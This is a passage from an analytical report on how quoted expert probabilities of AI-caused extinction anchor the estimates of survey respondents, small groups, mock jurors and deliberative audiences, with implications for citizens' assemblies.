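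Researchers can test which formats work best by asking about risks with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov and the institute had collected such forecasts from a few hundred people, and some formats seemed to produce more accurate answers than others. But the best format for lightning may not be the best for AI extinction, because nobody has experience of human extinction.

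### Whether experts would answer differently too

Briefings usually quote experts, so it matters whether experts' figures depend as heavily on how the question is asked as the graduates' did. As of September 2024, the institute had not given superforecasters or AI experts the list of examples. Karger thought anyone who relies on the 0.3% or the 3% should be more cautious, because graduates who had given similar numbers abandoned them so readily.

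The institute's employee who expected the format to matter less to people with considered views added that superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The critic who replied to that argument gave a hypothetical example. If the "1 in X" question lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. Both groups would then consider AI extinction about as likely as dying from lightning, and their much-discussed disagreement would disappear.

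Those factors are invented, and some evidence suggests that the participants' views were firm. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. But people who resist an opponent's arguments may still answer a reworded question differently. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a change of wording doubled the median. That effect is far smaller than a factor of 600,000, but none of the researchers' questions came with a list of rare events.

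### Estimates before and after one argument

In 2024 AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* described four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest poll. The organisers asked how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause extinction or "substantially" disempower humanity. This p(doom) question is broader than one about extinction alone. Each person then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

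People's estimates before reading anything had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. They answered using a text box, a slider or a set of buttons showing ranges, and those who used buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, one of the organisers, suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" drew attention to low answers and made them seem more acceptable. Television viewers in Schwarz's research and clinicians in Slovic's had reacted to response options in much the same way.

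But part of that gap may come from how the organisers turned ranges into single numbers. To calculate average changes, they replaced each range with roughly its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its two ends. Someone who believed the probability was 20% would click "5–25%" and be counted as about 11%. If the organisers compared starting answers the same way, people who used buttons would look less worried than people who typed the same beliefs into a box.

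People who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same point twice without remembering the number. An assembly that used sliders before and after a briefing could easily mistake this imprecision for changes of mind.

In the first poll, where the organisers listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates also said they found the argument fairly compelling. If the 28 people who changed their estimates had each been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the two rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

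The organisers concluded that the counterarguments had reversed the effect. They may be right, but they compared separate rounds, and the first had few people. The counterarguments also came last, so some of their influence could be a recency effect of the kind Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might cancel or even reverse the drop. A briefing that always puts the case for concern first and the rebuttal second may therefore be less balanced than it looks.

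In the largest poll, which included no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. Estimates rose by an average of about 1.3 percentage points for the ten texts that argued for a risk.

The eleventh text was a control. The organisers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from bottom at raising estimates but third from top for how compelling people found it. People may have meant that it was a convincing argument about music, in which case their ratings are reasonable but don't show what they thought of the threat. Other answers made less sense. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The small average rise after a real argument could include a lot of this noise.

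### The argument that quoted 5%

One of the ten arguments was that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%) on human extinction". It did worse at raising estimates than any other text, including the one about music. The organisers found this interesting because people constantly cite expert opinion in public to justify concern about AI.

Two readers independently offered the explanation that people moved towards the experts' figure of 5%. The median starting answer was 11%, so most people started above that figure, and "substantial credence" of 5% gave them a reason to worry less. If they gave the figure a weight of 39%, the average in the advice experiments, someone who started at 11% would fall to 8.7%, while someone who started at 2% would rise to 3.2%.

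Some of that movement would be reasonable. But the argument's 5% was for extinction alone, while the question also covered disempowerment, so a careful reader would have lowered their estimate less.

Chance could also explain the result. With 500 people and eleven texts, only about 45 people read each text, and only about 16 of them would have changed their answers. Going by the overall percentages, we would expect nine of those to move up and seven to move down. But even if all the texts had the same effect, one group would still come last, typically with about six people moving up and ten moving down. There would be a one in eleven chance that this was the group that read the argument from expert opinion.

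The ranking doesn't look completely random, since the control and the arguments that the organisers considered weak came near the bottom. This is a reason to take the last-place result seriously, but it doesn't show that the number caused it. People may distrust appeals to authority, or may find "experts are worried" less vivid than a description of how things go wrong.

AI Impacts published the individual answers, so the effect of the 5% figure can be tested more precisely. If reading the figure moved people's answers toward it, those who started below 5% should have gone up and those who started above it should have gone down. Some of this movement would happen anyway, because people who give an extreme answer partly by accident tend to give a less extreme one the next time. They should therefore be compared with people who started at similar levels but read one of the other texts.

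A new poll could also replace the 5% with a higher figure. One of the two readers suggested quoting named people with more extreme views. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. His estimate should raise more answers than it lowers if people move towards the number they read, but it should do as badly as the 5% if they dislike appeals to experts.

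### Words, percentages and rankings in 2023

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed Americans about AI extinction in April and June 2023, with about 2,400 people each time. It weighted the results to represent the US adult population. In April people chose from verbal options, but in June they gave a percentage.

| When | What people judged | How they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
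| April | AI extinction within 10 years | Words | 66% "not at all likely", 9% moderately likely or more |
| April | AI extinction within 50 years | Words | 46% "not at all likely", 22% moderately likely or more |
| April | Most likely cause of human extinction | One choice from a list | 4% chose AI, 42% nuclear war |
| June | AI extinction by 2100 | Percentage | Median 15%, mean 26%, most common answer about 1% |

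The answers given in words and those given as percentages seem to come from different populations. A newspaper could have reported in April that nearly half of Americans thought AI extinction within 50 years was not at all likely, and in June that half of Americans put the probability of it by 2100 at 15% or more.

The later survey asked about a period of 77 years rather than 50, so some increase was reasonable. A change in mood probably contributed little. Both surveys also asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, and the answers barely changed. The chance that a random respondent in June was more worried than a random respondent in April was 52%, where 50% would mean no change.

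Much of the difference probably comes from what people mean by the words. Rethink Priorities estimated from its June survey that only 13% of Americans would answer exactly zero, whereas 46% had chosen "not at all likely" when asked about the next 50 years. Even allowing for the longer period in the June question, many people must use "not at all likely" for a probability above zero. When asked for a percentage, they may answer 1%, which was the most common response.

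Results also vary between verbal questions. Shortly before the April survey, the polling firm YouGov found that 17% of Americans considered it very likely, and another 27% somewhat likely, that AI would cause human extinction. The combined 44% is twice the 22% who chose "moderately likely" or more for the next 50 years. YouGov set no time limit, so some people may have been thinking of the distant future.

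Asking for a single most likely cause made AI look like a minor concern. Someone who thinks nuclear war has a 10% chance of ending humanity and AI a 9% chance will choose nuclear war, and her worry about AI will not appear in the result. In the tournament's percentage survey, the graduates' median estimate for 2100 was 2% for both nuclear war and AI.

Two surveys can also produce different results when both use percentages. The graduates and the June sample, both recruited through Prolific, judged the same outcome by the same year, but the graduates' median was 2% and the June sample's was 15%. Rethink Priorities had weighted the June sample to match the whole adult population, not just graduates. The June respondents had also considered a statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement contained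 no probability, but it listed AI with pandemics and nuclear war and may have made extinction seem more likely. ChatGPT had also appeared since the tournament ended.

Quoting the AI researchers' median of 5% would probably raise the answers of people like the graduates (2%) and lower those of people like the June sample (15%). A briefing writer can't tell whether a figure will raise or lower members' estimates without first asking for them, and their answers will depend partly on how the organiser asks.

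### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment, even in 2025 or 2026, that randomly assigned people to see different expert probabilities of AI extinction and then compared their estimates. The AI Impacts poll came closest, but every version of its expert argument used the same 5% figure, so the effect of the number cannot be separated from the effect of mentioning experts.

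UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a related experiment about jobs. In March 2024 the political scientist Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, randomly divided survey respondents into four groups. Three groups each read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no date. People who expected the threat soon because of what they had read were not significantly more alarmed than people who had read a distant date. Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation risks are "stubborn".

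An expert's number evidently doesn't always change how people feel. But the result doesn't rule out anchoring, which is an effect on people's estimates. People who read "2030" might have given an earlier date than people who read "2060" without worrying more. People might also find a probability that everyone will die more disturbing than a date for job losses.

Researchers could easily test the effect of these figures directly by giving one group the superforecasters' 0.38%, another the safety leaders' 25%, and a third no figure, in otherwise identical texts. All three groups would then give a probability and rate the danger in words. Groups of 45, as in the AI Impacts poll, would be too small. They would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly the average effect in the legal experiments that included a group without an anchor. To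 have the same chance of detecting an effect half that size, researchers would need about 180 people per group.

It is harder than it was in 2023 to find a comparison group that has not seen an expert figure. In September 2026, Hubinger's estimate and others like it reached millions of people within days. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll taken after such warnings, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) the same day. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

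These results are not directly comparable with the 22% of April 2023 because the pollsters asked different questions, so they don't show that the experts' figures caused an increase. People can also be concerned about something they consider improbable. When YouGov asked about concern in 2023, Rethink Priorities objected that respondents might be reporting how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be or how anxious they felt. AI also advanced enormously in those three years, which would have given people a reason to worry even if no expert had given a probability.

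Random assignment would still work with people who had seen the news, because it would spread them evenly across the groups. A new figure would probably change their judgments less than it would have changed people's judgments in 2023, since many would already have "10%" in mind. Members of a citizens' assembly come from the same public, so the smaller effect would be the relevant one for an organiser.

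## Experiments on groups and mock juries

The people in those surveys answered alone, whereas members of an assembly would read the same briefing, hear the same witnesses and then talk to one another. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have compared groups with individuals to see whether discussion weakens a number's influence on their judgments. Discussion can weaken that influence on questions of fact, but there is little evidence that it does so for probabilities.

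### Groups compared with individuals

Whyte and Sebenius (1997), in *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment*, examined how multiple anchors affect individuals and groups. Researchers now cite their work as evidence that anchoring affects group judgments too. They also cite it to explain why groups might resist an outside number, because each member's opinion acts as another anchor and several different opinions can outweigh that number.

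*Are groups 'less behavioral'?* (Meub and Proeger, 2016) bears more directly on AI extinction because it included questions about probabilities. It compared individuals with groups of three on fifteen questions, five each about facts, probabilities and prices. The researchers chose the anchors by Jacowitz and Kahneman's percentile method and paid participants between 5 and 15 euros, depending partly on their accuracy. Across all the questions, the anchoring index was 0.34 for groups and 0.52 for individuals, according to a 2015 summary of an earlier version (*Meub and Proeger (2014), Are Groups Less Behavioral?*). Groups followed the anchors less than individuals did on the factual questions, but just as much on probabilities and prices.

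A group can correct a factual error if one member knows the right answer and can convince the others. No member of a citizens' assembly can settle the probability of AI extinction that way, so on this evidence discussion would give the assembly little protection.

Two other experiments also found that groups anchor about as much as individuals, though both found some benefit from working together. In *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts*, people saw a high or a low anchor, then chose alone, in a group, and alone again. Discussion moved their choices further from the anchor. *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions* used a business problem in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many will sell. Individuals and groups of three had several possible anchors and tended to choose one close to the best answer, but the groups made fewer errors. A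 newspaper seller's best order can be calculated, but citizens have no comparable way to work out whether 0.38% or 25% is the better estimate of the risk of AI extinction.

### A study that seems to disagree

Palombi, Nonino and Borgatti (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion about groups in *The effect of social network structure on group anchoring bias*. They formed 31 groups of four students, based on the students' answers about whose competence they trusted. In some groups everyone trusted everyone else, in some three members trusted the fourth but not each other, and in the rest nobody trusted anyone. The groups, and 140 students working alone, then estimated six quantities, such as Amazon's profit in 2015, after seeing a high or a low anchor. Palombi and colleagues concluded that groups centred on one trusted member anchor more than individuals do, and that groups without trust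 may too.

The researchers' own averages suggest the opposite. They converted each estimate into its percentile among the answers of people who had seen no anchor. A score of 50 means the anchor had no influence, and a wide gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor scores means it had a lot.

| Who estimated | How many | Average after low anchor | Average after high anchor | Gap (before rounding) |
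|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 140 | 28 | 74 | 45 |
| Groups with mutual trust | 10 | 27 | 77 | 50 |
| Groups centred on one trusted member | 10 | 40 | 76 | 36 |
| Groups without trust | 11 | 40 | 69 | 29 |

After a low anchor, individuals averaged 28 and groups centred on one member averaged 40. The individuals had moved further from 50, but Palombi and colleagues counted the higher score as the greater bias. Their combined index has a similar problem. For most questions it equals the plain average of the two scores, so it would be 50 whenever the two anchors shifted scores equally far in opposite directions, regardless of the size of the shift.

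Groups without trust anchored least and groups with mutual trust anchored most, judging by the size of the gap. People who trust each other may be quicker to accept a number that someone else accepts. But only about five groups of each kind saw each anchor on any one question, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. The table gives no good reason to think that groups are worse than individuals, or that a friendly, trusting group will correct an anchor.

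### When groups anchor less

*The anchoring-bias in groups* (De Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu, 2018) reports three studies in which cooperative groups followed anchors. Groups anchored less if they were accountable for how they reached their decision, or if their members were motivated to compete with one another.

Assembly members are supposed to cooperate, and this evidence suggests that cooperation leaves them open to anchoring. But an assembly that has to publish its reasons is also accountable, so it may resist anchoring better than a cooperative group that only has to produce an answer. Competition seems unwise for an organiser to encourage, even if it makes people more critical of a number.

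De Wilde and colleagues also asked how an anchor affects a group's decision. It might influence each member's initial opinion, or it might lead members to share mainly the information that fits it. They found evidence for the first and none for the second. If the same is true of an assembly, a quoted figure will have much of its effect before anyone speaks, and even a well-run discussion would start from opinions that have already shifted.

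### Why a shared figure does not average out

The average of many people's estimates is often closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates, because guesses that are too high partly cancel guesses that are too low. But when people have all seen the same number, their estimates tend to shift towards it, and averaging doesn't remove that shared shift.

Suppose everyone gives the quoted figure the same weight, *w*. Then:

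new average = (1 − *w*) × old average + *w* × quoted figure

The number of people does not appear in the formula. A thousand members are pulled just as far as ten.

We can apply it to the ten people in the earlier example, who put the probability of extinction at 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75%. We assume they give an expert figure a weight of 39%, the average in the advice experiments.

| Figure in the briefing | Mean | Median | Lowest and highest answers |
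|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 5% | 1% and 75% |
| 5% | 12.0% | 5% | 2.6% and 47.7% |
| 25% | 19.8% | 12.8% | 10.4% and 55.5% |

Quoting 25% instead of 5% raises both the mean and the median by 7.8 percentage points. Quoting either figure also narrows the range of answers from 74 points to 45. Members have only moved towards whichever number the briefing contained, but an organiser who saw only the narrower range might think they were converging on a well-founded view.

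When members' estimates have all shifted toward the same expert figure, discussion can make their agreement look like independent confirmation. For example, a member who settles on 13% after reading an expert figure of 25% in the briefing may hear three other members say 12%, 15% and 10%, and feel more confident because four people roughly agree. If the 25% partly shaped all four estimates, she is counting the same expert figure several times.

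### The first estimate spoken aloud

A group can also create its own anchor when one member states a number before the others give theirs. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, studied this with a model of people who speak in turn and revise their views as they listen. Even when the simulated members were fairly rational, their consensus depended on the order in which they spoke, and the first speaker had a disproportionate influence.

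In a simpler example of how this could happen, three members privately put the probability of AI extinction at 2%, 5% and 20%, an average of 9%. They speak in turn, and each after the first moves her estimate 39% of the way towards the one she has just heard before stating it.

- If the most worried member speaks first, the group hears 20%, 10.9% and 5.5%, which averages 12.1%.
- If the least worried member speaks first, the group hears 2%, 3.8% and 13.7%, which averages 6.5%.

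The first speaker's opinion makes up just over half of the average in both cases, because it also influences what the other two say. The last speaker's opinion makes up only a fifth. In the earlier example, where a citizen listened to two witnesses, the later figure counted for more because only the listener's final answer mattered. Here the average includes everyone's spoken estimate, and nobody had influenced the first speaker's.

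The briefing's figure and the first speaker's estimate can also reinforce each other. If the briefing quotes 25%, the first speaker has probably already moved towards it, and the rest of the group then adjusts to both.

Laboratory evidence on first speakers is thinner than the evidence on anchors from outside the group. Meub and Proeger note in *Anchoring in social context* that anchoring experiments have mostly given people working alone a neutral number from the experimenter, whereas anchors in auctions, property markets and forecasting come from other people's decisions. Palombi and colleagues noticed that when everyone in a group trusted one member, that person's preference spread quickly and tended to end the discussion. But this was an informal observation, and the trusted member does not always speak first.

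### Sharing numbers and sharing reasons

Two well-known experiments on numerical estimates produced different results, although neither gave participants an expert figure beforehand. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density, five times each. Some students could see other people's estimates between rounds. Their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

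Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported a better result in 2018, from a crowd of 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Working alone, people first answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and tried to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers.

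The students in Zurich exchanged only numbers, while the people in Buenos Aires could also explain how they had reached theirs. If someone estimates the height of the Eiffel Tower by comparing it to a hundred-storey building, others can check her method. Citizens might similarly set out the steps that would have to happen for AI to cause extinction, but they would then have to guess the probability of each step.

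The groups in Buenos Aires had another advantage, which an assembly might lack. They talked separately, so a mistake at one table did not affect the next, and averaging across tables could cancel it. If everybody had first read the same wrong height in a programme, the tables would probably have tended to err in the same direction. Small groups therefore protect an assembly from a dominant speaker at one table, but not from a figure in the briefing that every table has read.

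Both experiments also used questions with known answers, the kind on which Meub and Proeger found that groups have an advantage. Improved estimates about the Eiffel Tower after discussion don't show that discussion would also improve estimates of extinction risk.

### Numbers argued in court

Juries are the closest parallel to public deliberation about a probability, because jurors are ordinary people who decide on a number after hearing opposing sides argue about it. In a civil trial, the plaintiff (the person suing) may ask for a sum of money, and the defendant can propose a smaller one. Researchers imitate this with mock jurors, who read about or watch an invented case and then give a verdict.

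*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, the meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues mentioned earlier, combined 29 such studies covering 8,549 people. Correcting for unpublished studies lowers the average effect from 0.58 to 0.40 standard deviations when a figure is compared with no figure, and from 0.91 to 0.62 when a high figure is compared with a low one. Anchoring in court is therefore probably weaker than the published experiments suggest, but most of the effect remains after the correction. Studies of real rulings also provide evidence of anchoring.

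Jurors seem to distinguish only weakly between relevant and irrelevant figures. Compared with seeing no figure, the average effect was 0.59 for relevant figures, such as awards in similar cases, and 0.52 for irrelevant ones, such as an award on a television court show, a difference that could be due to chance. Birte Englich and colleagues found that even people who knew a prosecutor's demand was random gave sentences closer to it.

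Lawyers, judges and law students anchored slightly less than laypeople, but this difference could also be due to chance.

Very large figures may have less influence than moderate ones. Some lawyers fear that an absurd demand will backfire by making the plaintiff less credible. Bystranowski and colleagues found that moderate figures had the largest effects, though extreme ones still pulled awards towards them. This pattern is uncertain because the data include few extreme figures. If it holds for AI, a witness who says 25% might influence an assembly more than one who says 99%, even though 99% is further from what most members think.

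How people learned about a case might also matter. The effect of seeing or hearing a figure, compared with none, was 1.10 when mock jurors heard or watched a recording, 0.55 when they read a short summary and 0.43 when they read a longer one. Only ten of the results came from recordings, and those ten varied a lot. Still, members of an assembly hear witnesses in person, so experiments that use only short texts could understate the influence of a spoken figure.

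### Answering a high figure

A defendant who hears the plaintiff ask for a very large sum has to decide whether to suggest a smaller one. Many lawyers worry that naming any sum will sound like an admission of fault. In 2016, John Campbell and three colleagues published an experiment that tested this choice. Mock jurors received a shortened medical malpractice trial in which the plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for harms such as pain and suffering. The defendant responded in one of three ways:

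- suggesting that any award should be only $50,000
- ignoring the plaintiff's figure
- attacking the figure as outrageous

Each juror decided whether the defendant was liable and, if so, how much to award. The demand had a large effect on awards, which Bystranowski and colleagues calculate as 1.71 and 1.19 standard deviations in two comparisons from the experiment. If awards followed a bell curve, a random juror who had heard the high demand would award more than one who had heard the low demand about 89% of the time in the first comparison and 80% in the second.

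The defendant's response made some difference when the plaintiff had asked for $250,000. When the plaintiff had asked for $5 million, none of the three responses, including suggesting $50,000, effectively countered the influence of that figure. Suggesting $50,000 did not make jurors more likely to find the defendant liable, so the lawyers' fear seems unfounded.

Arithmetic may partly explain this. A juror who split the difference between a plaintiff's $5 million and a defendant's $50,000 would award $2,525,000. If the defendant had said zero, she would still award $2,500,000. Similarly, if citizens average experts' percentages, a sceptic's exact figure makes little difference.

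Wider research on rival figures has produced mixed results. In studies that compared a figure with none, the average standardised effect was 0.63 when the main figure stood alone and 0.40 when there was a rival. In studies that compared a high figure with a low one, the effect was larger with a rival (1.18) than without (0.84), though this second difference could easily be due to chance. These results don't necessarily conflict, because researchers calculate the effect by dividing the gap between two groups by the spread of people's answers. A rival figure that narrows the spread can therefore make the effect larger even if it also narrows the gap.

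The plaintiff may also gain from speaking first. Bystranowski and colleagues found an average effect of 0.82 for plaintiffs' demands and 0.24 for defendants' counteroffers, although only four results concerned counteroffers. Outside the courtroom, *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors* also found that the first of two anchors had more influence. But *Combined anchoring* (2021) found no effect of order among 475 German law students who read recommendations from the prosecution and the defence. Both recommendations influenced sentences, apparently by swaying different students. An assembly that responded this way would divide into two camps, as a minority of the shoppers in Greensboro did.

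### Differences between a jury and an assembly

Much of the research on mock juries is about individual jurors. Participants in the 2016 experiment never met, and the researchers simulated juries by combining each person's decision with those of eleven others chosen at random. Bystranowski and colleagues did not compare jurors who deliberated with jurors who decided alone, so their averages don't show whether deliberation would have reduced the effect. The experiments on small groups are better evidence about discussion, but the mock trials tell us more about how people respond to numbers put forward by opposing sides.

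Damages for pain also have no true value. A plaintiff's demand can make awards inconsistent between similar cases, but nobody can say that $300,000 was accurate and $400,000 was not. Whether AI will cause human extinction, however, is a question of fact, and an expert's figure can be evidence about it. Some movement toward a suggested figure that would look arbitrary in a jury could therefore be reasonable in an assembly.

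Jurors know that a plaintiff's lawyer wants a large award, which gives them an obvious reason to discount the demand, but they still follow it. Members of an assembly may see a researcher as more neutral and give her figure more weight.

Juries and assemblies also make different kinds of decisions. A jury that awards damages has to agree on one sum, so a figure that shifts jurors' numbers directly affects the award. An assembly usually votes on recommendations, and its members can all vote for independent safety tests even if they disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

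In the 2016 experiment, the closest thing to such a vote was the yes-or-no decision on liability. The higher demand made jurors slightly less likely to find the defendant liable but greatly increased the damages they awarded when they did. On average, the plaintiff still gained from asking for more. An alarming probability might likewise make a few members of an assembly distrust the witness while raising everyone's estimates.

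Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein found in 1996 that a higher demand increased awards without changing how severe people thought the injury was. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues' account of punitive damages could explain this. They proposed that jurors mostly agree about how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was and how severely to punish it, but have no settled way of turning that judgment into dollars, so they rely on whatever number is available. Citizens may have the same difficulty turning "a serious danger" into a percentage. If so, a quoted figure could change their answers without changing how worried they are, as the scale-distortion account also predicts.

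## Deliberative events that measured opinion before and after

Most participants in the experiments on groups and mock juries had no real stake in the answer. Members of the public have also discussed real risks and technologies with experts at deliberative events, and some organisers surveyed them before and after. One of these events was about AI extinction.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a lecture at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models might interpret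 human goals better because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked for the probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the same outcome AI Impacts had asked researchers about in 2023, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges instead of typing a number. The first survey was completed by 129 people and the second by 113, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people who completed both.

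The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. Of the 89 people, 29 (33%) chose a higher range the second time, 6 (7%) chose a lower one and 54 (61%) chose the same one. Chance does not plausibly explain this pattern, because a split this uneven would occur less than once in 8,000 times if the 35 people who changed had been equally likely to go up or down.

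The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. The median could only move from the midpoint of one answer range to the midpoint of the next, so a few people crossing the 60% line might have been enough to add 20 points. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or higher rose only from 57% to 65%.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
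|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, also raised their estimate. People's estimates were not significantly related to their familiarity with the subject before the event, but afterwards those who knew less tended to give higher estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. That is possible, but only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so the group's fall could easily be due to chance.

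The overall pattern probably arose because people who had already heard a great deal about AI risk had less to learn from the talk. But participants reported their familiarity only after the event, so those whose opinions had just changed might have concluded that they had known little before. This would make the less familiar groups look easier to persuade than they were.

If the pattern is real, it matters for citizens' assemblies, because members chosen by lot are likely to resemble the newcomers more than the experts. It may also help explain what changed people's views. In Plous's surveys on nuclear war, a number influenced people about equally whether or not they knew the subject. At Harvard, familiarity made a large difference, as we would expect if people were responding mainly to arguments. This is weak evidence, though, because *50 Years of Anchoring* found that anchors also had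 less effect on people who knew more.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among those who had known little. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that they had genuinely updated their beliefs. But the students in Zurich who saw one another's estimates also became more confident, and their average did not become more accurate. Hearing an authoritative speaker might likewise make people more confident for good or bad reasons.

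These results may not apply to an assembly. Soares argued one side, and although Kestin raised objections, nobody gave a talk for the other. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and before it began their median estimate was already ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. Some may have felt expected to give a higher number after the talk. The 40 people who completed only the first survey might have reacted differently from those who completed both.

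Soares also co-wrote the paper that measured the effect of his own talk, and his co-author had moderated the discussion. They describe most of these problems openly, and the anonymous survey would have made it easier to disagree with the speaker. Still, an organiser with no stake in the result would be better placed to run such a study.

The study had no control group that answered both surveys but missed the talk. Kestin and Soares do not report whether anyone quoted a probability during the hour, but they recorded the event, so another researcher could check. Even if nobody quoted one, the audience had already read in the title that everyone would die, so the first survey did not measure opinions formed without any outside claim about the risk.

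### A lowest answer of "under 5%"

The seven answer options covered every probability from zero to 100%, but they divided the low end very coarsely. This table shows where some published figures would fall, although the figures are not all responses to the same question.

| Answer offered | Description beside it | Published figures in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | Tournament superforecasters (0.38%), tournament AI experts (3%) |
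| 5–20% | Unlikely | AI researchers' median (5%), language models' median (10%) |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | AI safety leaders' median (25%) |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | Irving (about 50%) |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | Williams (70%) |
| 80–95% | Very likely | None of those in this report |
| Above 95% | Near certain | Yampolskiy (99%) |

The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of eight, but both groups would have had to choose "under 5%", as would LeCun, who believes the risk is effectively zero. The survey would have shown no change if Kestin's objections had persuaded someone to lower their estimate from 4% to 0.04%. If Soares had persuaded someone to go from 4% to 6%, it would have recorded a rise of ten percentage points, because the midpoint of their answer range would have moved from 2.5% to 12.5%.

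The descriptions might have pushed some answers up. A person who thought the risk was 3% and took it seriously might avoid an option that was also described as "impossible". The 5–20% range would then seem closer to their opinion, and if they chose it, the survey would record their estimate as 12.5%.

Five of the seven options began at 20% or higher, and the middle one was 40–60%, which contained the audience's median before the talk. People who go to such a lecture are often worried already, but the options could also have contributed to their high estimates, as response options did in the research by Schwarz and Slovic. Kestin and Soares list the ranges among the possible reasons the audience's estimates were so much higher than the researchers'.

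The coarse ranges don't undermine the finding that more people moved up than down. But an assembly using the same ranges couldn't tell whether quoting the superforecasters' 0.38% instead of the experts' 3% affected members who already considered extinction unlikely.

### Forecasters who argued for weeks

Four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did little to bring the superforecasters' and experts' views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format in April and May 2023, an "adversarial collaboration" in which 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

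The sceptical and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

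| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

In percentage points, the concerned group's median moved about a fifth of the way towards the sceptics', while the sceptics' median hardly moved. In log-odds, the concerned group moved about 5% of the way and the sceptics about 3%. People in the advice experiments moved 39% of the way towards an adviser's figure on average. The concerned group and the sceptics knew each other's figures for two months but gave them much less weight, although this comparison is rough because it uses group medians.

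Some of the fall from 25% to 20% had causes other than the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The institute had also picked people who disagreed strongly, and extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people are asked again.

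The participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they failed to converge. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides together, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The disagreement seemed to come from more general assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones.

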